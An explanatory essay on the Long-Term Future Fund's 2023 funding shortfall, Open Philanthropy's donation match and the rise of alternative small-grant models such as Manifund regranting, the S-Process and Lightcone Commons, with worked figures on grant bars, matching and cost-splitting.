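# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding shortfall and the case for more independent AI safety funders

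## The fund and its sources of money before the 2023 shortfall

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and paid them out as small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It funded work on catastrophic risks, meaning dangers large enough to damage humanity's long-run prospects, especially from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. In its last years, most of the money went to AI safety, the work of keeping powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. EA Funds, the organisation that ran LTFF, also managed three other funds, including the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which paid for community-building in effective altruism. Many of LTFF's donors and grantees belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

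LTFF specialised in funding individuals, small projects and organisations too new to have a track record. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, list some typical grants in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). These include $23,544 to Daniel Filan for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk research, and $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

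### How the fund worked

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, set up the four funds in February 2017 for people who wanted to give well but had little time to study charities. Donors chose a cause and a manager chose the recipients. Every manager came from either GiveWell, which evaluates charities, or Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. One of its staff, Nick Beckstead, ran LTFF alone. In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the centre said that at worst a donation would just add to Open Philanthropy's spending in the same area, which it considered a great outcome. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, an early progress report, put LTFF's donations at only $118,342.

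The question of how independent LTFF was from Open Philanthropy arose early in the fund's history. Beckstead had meant to use the fund for grants that he liked but could not make through Open Philanthropy. He found few, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in these areas grew faster than he had expected, and he stepped down in 2018. *EA Funds—An update from CEA* announced his departure and the centre's plan to try a committee in his place. The centre had also begun to worry that having managers from only two organisations would narrow the range of views behind funding decisions.

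Asya Bergal joined the committee in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. Until then, LTFF had taken applications in three rounds a year. Bergal replaced the rounds with a form that anyone could submit at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written on leaving the post, Bergal guesses that the open form brought in good projects that funders with deadlines or narrower remits never saw. It also brought in a great many applications. The table shows Bergal's counts, along with shares and averages calculated from them.

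| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total value of grants | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $34,600 |

The average grant hardly changed in size, so the growth came from the number of grants. The share of applicants who received money almost doubled not long before the fund's shortfall, but about eight of those twelve months came before November 2022, when funding for the whole field shrank.

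Zhang and Parikh report that the fund paid out $12 million in calendar 2022, while Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, gives about $10 million across some 250 grants. Neither source explains the difference. The calculations below use the $12 million figure, which comes from a breakdown of what all four funds paid out that year.

Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. The fund managers had other jobs, mostly in the fields they were funding, and gave LTFF between three and ten hours a week. One estimate in Zhang's question-and-answer thread put the total work at 1.5 full-time posts. The reliance on part-time managers was partly deliberate. EA Funds wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that people who spend most of their week doing research or running organisations can judge such work better than full-time grantmakers,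 who have little contact with it.

The drawbacks were slowness and some clubbiness. Bergal reports a median reply time of 29 days and a mean of 54, and says the culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". A single manager looked at most applications before the chair gave a second opinion. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, added in a comment that people with so little time leaned on their own networks. Although anyone could apply, LTFF found it easy to fund applicants whom effective altruists already knew and was much less likely to identify promising strangers.

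### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of LTFF's funding and 84% of EAIF's in 2022, according to Zhang and Parikh. A footnote gives the total donations as $7.4 million for LTFF and $10 million for EAIF, so Open Philanthropy gave roughly $3 million and $8.4 million respectively. LTFF spent $12 million that year, well before it appealed for help. This was $4.6 million more than it received, and the difference presumably came from earlier donations. On the lower spending total of $10 million, the difference was still $2.6 million.

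The 40% figure understates LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which also paid the entire operations budget of EA Funds, as Parikh disclosed in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). That budget was about $700,000 a year for all four funds, according to a reply in the comments on the update. Without it, LTFF would have needed another source of money to process its grants.

The two organisations also shared people. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of LTFF, and Max Daniel, the chair of EAIF, did so in November 2022. Both worked for the funds as volunteers. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to hear updates and give advice.

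Parikh notes, however, that most of LTFF's money had come from other sources, that Open Philanthropy as an institution saw little of what the fund did, and that Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund carried few restrictions. Still, Parikh recalls several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh, or even the Open Philanthropy employee assessing EA Funds, considered necessary. Kagan also remembered managers relying on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation. Managers can defer to a funder in this way without being told to, and a contract without restrictions does little to prevent it.

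### Four terms, and a case of offsetting

A small example helps explain the terms that the fund's managers and donors used. Suppose a fund has $300,000 and receives ten applications for $50,000 each, eight of which are good enough to fund.

The fund is *funding-constrained* because it is $100,000 short of the $400,000 that the eight good projects cost. Its *funding bar* is the score or judged quality that an application must reach. The shortage raises that bar from the level of the eighth-best project to that of the sixth. The *marginal grant* is the grant that an additional donation would pay for. A new $50,000 would pay for the seventh project, however good the first six are. *Offsetting*, which grantmakers often call funging, means that one funder gives less because another has given more. If a foundation responds to the new $50,000 by cutting its own gift from $100,000 to $50,000, the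 fund still has $300,000 and the seventh project still gets nothing.

LTFF's donors had reason to worry that their gifts might displace Open Philanthropy's. Zhang and Parikh concede that when Open Philanthropy gave fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could lead it to give EA Funds a dollar less and spend that dollar on its other projects. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced those grants with a temporary match of public donations, partly to remove this problem.

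Comments on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 document a case of offsetting that did not involve LTFF. An AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's budget scenarios, less the $200,000. The commenter who raised the case first accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised, but later withdrew the accusation and apologised. The grantee admitted it had not made clear that some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money was available for other uses. The outcome is still awkward for a small funder, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant in effect gave Open Philanthropy $200,000 more to spend on its own priorities.

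### The collapse of FTX

Through most of 2022 there was a second very large donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founders meant to give much of their wealth to effective altruist causes, and its grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, spent heavily on AI safety and pandemic prevention. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund shut down. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* repeats figures that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had compiled that year: $16.5 billion for FTX's founders and $22.5 billion for Open Philanthropy. On that count, about 42% of the movement's prospective money disappeared. The post objects that the count leaves out donors such as the Gates Foundation. That is a fair point about global health, the post's main concern, but such donors are little help to someone looking for a stipend to study AI alignment.

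Open Philanthropy also had less money. Its available assets fell by half, then recovered to three quarters of their peak. It raised its standard for longtermist grants (those aimed at the far future). According to one commenter's summary under Zhang and Parikh's post, about half of its earlier longtermist grants would have failed the new standard.

Private donors were also giving less. Without the 40% that came from Open Philanthropy, LTFF's $7.4 million for 2022 falls to about $4.4 million, or some $370,000 a month. By August 2023, Parikh expected about $120,000 a month by default. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure may include money from other institutions, but the drop is too big for that to explain it all. Parikh blamed part of it on weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices, and admitted spending little time looking after donors.

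After FTX collapsed, projects that had lost its money, or had counted on getting it, turned to the remaining funders. Bergal writes that the collapse brought LTFF more applications and made each decision harder, because a refusal mattered more when applicants had fewer other places to ask. The collapse also worsened the fund's staff shortage, because Kagan, who sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, was swamped by the aftermath and left.

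### Wentworth's report of July 2023

For several months it was hard to tell from outside whether the field was short of money. The common view dated from when money was plentiful and grantmakers said they lacked good people and projects to fund. John Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed "within the past month or two". Wentworth was living on an LTFF grant at the time and researched AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. This change implied that donors who had held back should give now, that applicants might do better by asking for less, and that grants to train newcomers had become harder to justify.

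Wentworth acknowledged that the evidence was thin. It was mostly word of mouth from grantmakers, plus two specifics: LTFF could not afford all the grants it wanted to make, and Lightspeed Grants, a new fast-turnaround funding round, had received far more worthwhile applications than it could fund. Some commenters thought the change had come earlier, with the fall of FTX. Others said that nearly everyone's money ultimately came from Open Philanthropy. One believed that Open Philanthropy had supplied two-thirds of LTFF's money, which Parikh's account contradicts.

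Commenters also disagreed about the cause. One had asked Open Philanthropy staff, who said that they had too few qualified people to hand out AI safety grants fast enough. Another compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022, counting 53 from Open Philanthropy, with a median of $239,000, and 135 from LTFF, with a median of $19,000. If a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, a funder short of staff will favour large ones. Open Philanthropy would then be limited by staff time and LTFF by money, so a researcher who wanted $20,000 could fail to get it from either. An Open Philanthropy employee estimated in Zhang's thread that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

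In August, Lightspeed's organiser gave firmer figures in reply to *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023). Its author had spent about six months asking people in the field how tight money was, without getting a clear answer, and had started a project on a mistaken estimate of the chances of a grant. The organiser replied that the round had drawn about 600 requests, totalling $150 million at the applicants' default budgets and $350 million at their maximum. The organiser judged $15 million to $20 million of these requests worth funding by the standard of earlier LTFF grants, and expected to give out between $5 million and $10 million.

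The $150 million in requests is weak evidence of a shortage, since anyone can ask for money. The organiser's figure of $15 million to $20 million is much stronger evidence, though it is one person's judgement. A commenter under Wentworth's post had modelled the same round from outside and guessed that high-quality requests came to only $2 million to $3 million, which the available money would have covered. But that model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, and the organiser had evaluated the applications.

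A sceptical reader commented under the EA Forum copy of Wentworth's post that LTFF's website showed $2 million in the bank. The fund replied that the true balance was $1.8 million and that it had already promised part of this to grantees. It was still paying out more each month than it took in, even after raising its bar for grants twice since November 2022, first because the field as a whole had less money and then because its own was running low.

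## The 2023 appeal: how large the gap was and what more money would buy

On 2 August 2023, when LTFF was already short of money, Caleb Parikh announced that EA Funds would separate from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the steps for separating earlier that year, and both organisations wanted a visibly independent funder of small projects. The separation meant that LTFF would have to raise several times as much from the public as it had recently.

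### The terms of the separation

Parikh announced that both fund chairs, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, were stepping down, Max Daniel from EAIF that day and Asya Bergal from LTFF in October. Neither had a successor yet. Parikh also stopped the regular meetings with Claire Zabel and arranged to meet a board member from outside Open Philanthropy. The separation was partial, since ordinary fund managers could still work at Open Philanthropy, and Parikh wrote only that EA Funds was unlikely to let a fund chair do so.

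The larger change was that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a six-month match. It would add $2 to every $1 that other people donated, up to $3.5 million per fund, so $1.75 million from donors would use up a fund's whole match. The match excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million. Zabel explained that matching such donors could leave the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors.

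Zabel added that the match "should not necessarily be interpreted as a strong endorsement". It was meant to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them. But Zabel said the funds had reasonable processes and had found worthwhile projects that Open Philanthropy had missed.

Michael St Jules, commenting on Zhang and Parikh's appeal later that month, suggested that the match might be an exit grant, like the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice reform work after deciding that the work no longer met its standard. The funds may have fallen short of Open Philanthropy's new, higher standard, or Open Philanthropy may have preferred to pick its own grants. Parikh had already cited the match, and years of large grants before it, as evidence that Open Philanthropy thought well of the funds. Zabel's statement fits either account.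 Open Philanthropy did not stop supporting the funds altogether. *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) describes two later grants from it totalling $602,000, but these mostly paid the salaries of staff who process grants, and a funder can pay for that without wanting to fund the grants themselves.

The value of the match to donors also depended on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, where Zabel said the matching money would otherwise probably go. Zhang worked out the effect in the comments. Suppose a donor thinks that Open Philanthropy's next dollar does *v* times as much good as LTFF's. A gift of $1 then also moves $2 from a use worth *v* to a use worth 1, so the total gain is 1 + 2(1 − *v*). The match makes a dollar worth $1.20 if *v* is 0.9, $2.80 if *v* is 0.1, and the full advertised $3 only if *v* is 0. The formula also implies that a donor who puts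 *v* above 1.5 should not give at all.

### How large the gap was

Zhang and Parikh's post of 29 August has the fullest calculation of the gap. LTFF wanted to grant $1 million a month, about its 2022 rate based on the higher of the two published totals. It also wanted $200,000 for its share of EA Funds' running costs.

| LTFF, over six months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money wanted | $6.2 million |
| Expected from donors without an appeal | $0.7 million |
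| Match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |
| Further donations that Open Philanthropy would match | $1.05 million |
| Match on those donations | $2.1 million |
| Further donations with no match | about $0.95 million |

Donors therefore had to give another $2 million, and only about the first half of it would be matched. EAIF wanted $5 million and expected $0.4 million from donors, so it needed another $1.3 million, all of which would be matched.

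Parikh's announcement four weeks earlier had estimated that LTFF needed only $1.27 million in extra donations. Parikh multiplied the expected shortfall of $640,000 a month by six months, then divided by three because each donated dollar would bring two more. This appears to ignore the cap on matching. Together with the $720,000 Parikh expected anyway, $1.27 million would have drawn about $4 million in matching, half a million more than Open Philanthropy had offered. Allowing for the cap raises the estimate to about $1.78 million. Parikh's estimate also left out running costs, which account for nearly all of the remaining difference from the later estimate.

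The target of $1 million a month was an estimate of what it would cost to fund everything above a bar that Bergal had set after November 2022, based on how much money and how many unfunded projects there were across the field. Earlier in August, Zhang and Parikh had estimated the cost at the same bar to be roughly $5 million for six months, rather than $6 million. On their figure, donors needed to add only about $1 million, and Open Philanthropy would have matched all of it. Raising the target by a fifth doubled what donors had to find, because the match ran out.

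### Scores, thresholds and example grants

Zhang and Parikh gave the lower figure in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), which they wrote with help from Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager. They wanted donors to judge the fund by its marginal grants.

One manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. In principle, a zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. Other managers could add their own scores, and LTFF funded the application if the average was above the bar. The bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared.

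LTFF had put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it knew how much money it would have, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). One person who had applied at the end of April had emailed twice in four months without an answer and did not know whether the hold was the reason. The fund apologised in a reply for the delay and the missed emails.

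To show what each level of funding would buy, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, added up their costs from the top down, and grouped them by how much LTFF would have to raise to reach them. Parikh and Zhang drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang blended them into fictional ones to protect the applicants. Each level of funding also covers the higher-ranked groups, so with $1.2 million, LTFF would fund nearly everything in the first two groups and $200,000 worth of the third.

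| Raised over six months | Funding bar | Examples of what the money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting language models; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
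| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to try a new research area, after an earlier training grant produced little |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think especially useful |

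The $1 million row roughly matches what LTFF could count on from its reserves and firm promises, and the bar of 2.9 lay between that row and the next. A donor in August was therefore paying for grants like those in the third row, or slightly better. These grants look respectable, and it is hard to tell from their descriptions that they are worse than the ones above them. The decline is much easier to see further down, where LTFF would be funding someone whose last grant had led nowhere, or sending a student to a conference with a paper that LTFF's managers doubted.

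Zhang also described a typical application near the bar, in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' pay for a research project. The applicant's mentor is excited about it, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant shows interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a little short of 2.5 and just clear 2.0.

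Zhang and Parikh warned that the scores behind the examples were imprecise except near the threshold, because managers were judging whether a grant would clear the bar and did not try to measure its value per dollar. A grant that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2. The managers also used the scale differently. One gave projects that looked mildly harmful a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote it, while another gave them negative scores and offered to withdraw these if others disagreed. A reader pointed out that drawing grants at random, regardless of size, could over-represent small ones, when donors care about where the dollars go. LTFF's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th.

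These problems matter least near the funding bar, which is where an extra donation would go. The ranking is good evidence that LTFF's managers preferred the third row to the fourth, but poor evidence of how much better the first row was than the third. It provides no evidence on whether the managers were right.

In November, when the fund had a better idea of its income, Parikh and Zhang published a narrower list of ten fictional applications, each based on one to three real ones that LTFF had rejected by a small margin. The cheapest was $7,000 for four months' research on how AI models learn social norms, and the most expensive was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research. A third, for $10,000, would have paid for an immigration lawyer for a British specialist in AI ethics who needed a green card to take a policy job in the US government. The ten totaled $467,000, which donors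 could have covered with about $156,000 because the match was still open. Parikh told readers to give more if these applications looked better than their next best option, and less if they did not.

### Objections from inside and outside the fund

Zhang and Parikh listed some reasons not to give. LTFF had less control over its grantees than an employer has over staff, so it was less able to stop a harmful project. Its grants also encouraged talented people to live from one small stipend to the next when they might have done more good in a job. Zhang and Parikh thought neither problem was likely to go away.

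Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran Lightspeed Grants, considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities of his grantmaking career. Funding them would take about $430,000 from donors. Many came from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun there. But Habryka was "honestly unsure" about the value of funding beyond about $2 million, less than half of the shortfall. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, put the useful amount at $2 million to $3 million.

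Habryka explained in Zhang's question-and-answer thread that LTFF had too few staff and replied too slowly to make good use of a very large sum. The fund's website still promised a decision within eight weeks, but some applicants waited far longer. Ryan Carey, a commenter in the thread, wrote that if LTFF could not manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about every comparable funder, and Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in applications over one or two years. Another commenter, with long experience of raising money for charities, guessed that LTFF's average of about two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. LTFF may not have been unusually slow, but more money would not have fixed the delays unless some of it paid for staff.

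Some donors distrusted the fund's choices. One longtime donor, responding to Parikh's announcement, said EAIF and LTFF looked like a "slush fund" for friends of Open Philanthropy and of the charity that housed EA Funds. The donor later conceded that this might be out of date, or unfair to LTFF in particular, but maintained that the movement preferred its own members to outside experts, for example on how diseases spread through the air. Zhang asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applications, but the donor would discuss them only in private, so outsiders could not assess them. The managers' reliance on their own networks made the suspicion reasonable, though it does not show that any particular grant was a favour.

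A user of the online forum LessWrong said they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not feared that AI safety money actually helps make AI more powerful. With the match, that gift would have paid for about $1 million of grants. Zhang declined to reassure them, replying that hardly any work aimed at the long-term future could be more than 60% or 70% likely to do more good than harm.

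Other donors wondered whether to wait until December, when many people make their yearly gifts. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the funds as $140 three months later, or about $350 after six months, when the match would have ended. Tyler Maule, a donor, found the first figure implausible. He argued that most of the example grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so LTFF could pay half immediately and the rest when the December money came in. If waiting brought in 40% more money, Maule would rather support 14 researchers in instalments than 10 in full. Zhang answered that people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that the fund could not plan around money nobody had promised, though it could borrow against a firm commitment.

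Maule then offered to give to LTFF immediately if EA Funds would pass 120% of the sum to its animal welfare fund in December. This was in effect a loan at 20% interest over three or four months, half the premium Parikh had guessed. Zhang said the fund might accept if it was still badly short of money in late September and had no lower bids. Parikh's figure was probably too high for donors who could make a binding promise, but Zhang's reply is more convincing for those who only intended to give later.

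Zhang's deeper worry was that a long shortage would make itself worse. LTFF needed good applications, good managers and money, and each was hard to get without the others. It had to replace Bergal as chair, and a strong candidate would not want to run a fund with little to give away. Applicants would eventually stop applying. Zhang thought that if donations stayed at around $100,000 a month, LTFF would have to consider shrinking or closing. The first dollars raised by the appeal would therefore help sustain the fund as well as pay for grants, but this added value depended on the fund being worth preserving, which Carey doubted.

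### What the appeal raised

By 13 September, LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and very firm promises. The match brought this to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month against the target of $1 million. Zhang reported that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for those six months, though it could still make good use of more. The fund could pay for everything in the $1 million group of examples and about half of the $5 million group. It had also passed the $2 million beyond which Habryka was unsure.

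Giving then slowed. By mid-November donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million that Open Philanthropy would match. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, only about $90,000 a month had come in since September, less than Parikh had expected without an appeal. The slowdown fits Zhang's earlier suspicion that some regular donors were making their usual gifts early. December gifts made up the difference, and on 21 December Zhang announced that donations had reached LTFF's matching limit.

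LTFF had therefore secured at least $5.25 million, slightly more than the target in the post on example grants and about 15% less than the $6.2 million in the appeal. Donors had reached the cap almost six weeks before the offer was due to end. In hindsight, a dollar given in August probably did not add three dollars to the fund's total. It used up money that would have matched a later gift, except where the match had persuaded the later donor to give. The early donors certainly provided money in September, when LTFF had good applications on hold.

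EAIF, the fund that had depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy, had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by the same date. Its other donors had given about $650,000 towards the match, 50% more than Parikh had expected for the whole six months. Even so, Zhang did not expect EAIF to claim the rest by the end of January, and it was on course to leave more than $2 million of Open Philanthropy's offer unused.

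## Regranting and shared funding rounds, 2023 to 2026

LTFF's appeal was meant to keep one committee funded. During the same months, others were trying different ways of making small grants. Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, gave individuals their own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had several evaluators divide the money in a single round.

### How Manifund's regranting works

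Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It divides a pool of donors' money among *regrantors*, people it trusts to spot good projects. Regrantors can recommend grants from their own budgets without persuading a committee. Manifund reviews and pays the grants, and the regrantor's reasons usually appear on the project's public page. Donors can back a particular regrantor or propose a new one, and Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% to its running costs.

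The idea of regranting came largely from the FTX Future Fund, which gave out regranting budgets in 2022. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, acknowledged this in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (2026). The post was about hiring Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm, who had served a prison sentence after FTX collapsed.

By mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,000, less than half of LTFF's average in 2022–23. Manifund counts 13 regrantors in the 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and accounted for $2 million of the total. About three quarters of the programme's 146 grants were for roughly $10,000 or less, and some were much smaller, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo.

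Eight larger projects received more than half of the $2 million. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors, one of whom had asked it to apply. Another $135,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had run Lightspeed Grants. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000 of that, though he admitted he had intended his budget for individuals studying whether AI models scheme against their users. Regrantors can find obscure people, but they are also free to fund organisations they and their friends already admire.

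### Manifund's evidence that it works

Manifund's main evidence for regranting is its support of Timaeus, an AI safety research group. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Timaeus its initial funding, a total of $143,000. Timaeus grew and later merged with another organisation, Resolution. The merged organisation won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was the largest AI safety grant that funder had ever made. Manifund values its regrantors' "stake" at $7.6 million, or 53 times what they gave.

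The calculation comes from start-up investing, where an early investor's shares become more valuable when later investors pay a higher price. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million, which is just under 5% of the $160 million. Manifund was claiming credit for only that share of the later grant; claiming all of it would have produced a multiple of about 1,100. Manifund had budgeted $5.2 million for regranting in its entire history, so it concluded that this one success had more than paid for the programme.

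That conclusion is fragile. Charities have no shares, so the size of the stake depends on how much credit Timaeus deserves for the merged organisation's success, and how much credit its first funders deserve for Timaeus's success. If the right figure is a third lower than Manifund's, the grants no longer cover the $5.2 million. The conclusion also depends on whether Timaeus would have found the money elsewhere, and whether Coefficient Giving would have made a similar grant to Resolution without the merger.

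Manifund also chose the example after seeing how its grants turned out. It had an AI system, Claude, rank all its past grants in hindsight, and used six of the best in its fundraising post. Manifund is open about this, and argues that a few big successes can justify a programme that expects most grants to achieve little. That is a reasonable way to run a fund, but any funder with a few hundred grants can select its best one, so the example doesn't show that regrantors choose better than committees. Testing that would require valuing LTFF's 2023 grants in the same way and comparing the two portfolios.

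A more awkward problem is that the measure of success counts projects Manifund backed that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, later wanted to fund. An excellent project that never appealed to Coefficient Giving would add nothing to the score, although funding such projects is one of the main reasons to have other funders. The $7.6 million is therefore better evidence that regrantors can predict a large funder's choices than that they can correct its mistakes.

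A much smaller grant is a more persuasive example. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor, learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Grantees have reason to praise their funders, and Long might have founded Eleos anyway. But the story explains what the money changed, and the grant happened because a regrantor noticed Long, who had not applied for one.

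### What regrantors can miss

Zhang pointed out that a proposal on Manifund might never be evaluated, whereas every LTFF application had a manager responsible for it. A proposal can sit on the website until its deadline passes because each regrantor is busy or assumes someone else will look at it. Zhang also objected that applicants could not share private information, such as a plan to leave their job. Bergal thought that regrantors relying on their own contacts would miss good applications.

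Manifund replies that every grantmaker, including the professionals, has a limited view, and that regrantors with different jobs, specialities and home towns should notice different things. It adds that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k", because each person starts with the best opportunity they know of. It also considers regranting easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff.

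This only partly addresses Bergal's concern. More regrantors means more networks, but someone whom none of them knows is no better off, and Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. It doesn't address Zhang's complaint about privacy, because regrantors are meant to publish their reasons for grants. But publishing them lets readers take possible conflicts of interest into account. For example, one regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects.

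Manifund wants to raise between $2 million and $5 million for its 2026 programme. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, for a total of $4 million in starting budgets. Most of the remaining $1 million would go to regrantors who choose grants well. Manifund also wants regrantors at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, now that many of them can sell shares.

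### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on individuals' independent judgement, but has them evaluate the same applications at the same time. It mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. It uses the *S-Process*, short for "Simulation Process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes in its report on a round with six evaluators, or "recommenders".

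Each recommender draws up a *marginal value function* for each project they evaluate, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth given what the project has already received. The first $50,000 might pay a researcher's salary and be worth a great deal, while the next $50,000 might fund a second, less promising study. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn and gives each one's next slice of money to the project where that recommender values the next dollar most. As a project receives more, its next dollar is worth less, so later money goes to other projects. Funders can test different ways of dividing their money among the recommenders and see which grants would result.

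LTFF averaged scores, so one sceptic could pull a project below the funding threshold. In the S-Process, by contrast, one enthusiastic recommender with enough money to direct can fund a project that the others think is worthless.

Lightspeed Grants used the same technology in 2023, with a shorter deadline. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants apply by July 6th* named Tallinn as the primary funder and called for applications that took an hour or two to write. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, well short of what its organiser had considered worth funding. These grants were part of the $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for the second half of 2023.

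By 2026 the number of applications was straining the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the latest round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. The fund expects about 30 hours' work from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz regularly spent more, sometimes several times as much, and still felt "starved for time". Recommenders had to engage with every application repeatedly, including those far outside their knowledge.

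### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a successor to Lightspeed. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators don't have to review every application and can stick to subjects they understand. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects themselves, or they can rank the evaluators and have their money allocated according to the evaluators' rankings.

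When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose funder A has a budget of $3 million and funder B has $1 million. A wants a project to receive $100,000, and B wants it to receive $150,000.

| | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to fund | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000, which only B wants to fund | $0 | $50,000 |
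| **Total** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |

Without B, A would have paid the full $100,000. B's $75,000 therefore adds $50,000 to the project and frees $25,000 for A to spend elsewhere. The rule still allows offsetting, but it sets the terms in advance and benefits both funders, since B would have had to pay $150,000 without A. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy offset the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant, it moved second and kept the whole saving. Habryka thinks this is why donors to charities like to go last, whereas investors in companies like to go first.

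A could still cheat by leaving the project off its list, so that B pays for all of it. However, other funders can see the effect and revise their own lists before the round closes. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but not without everyone noticing.

Habryka has also built regranting into the platform. A funder can give a chosen regrantor a budget for immediate grants, so projects that need money quickly do not have to wait for the quarterly round. If the evaluators in the next round agree with a grant, money from that round refills the regrantor's budget. For example, if a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators then award it $50,000, the first $10,000 refills the budget and the project gets the other $40,000. The regrantor loses budget only if the evaluators decline to fund the project.

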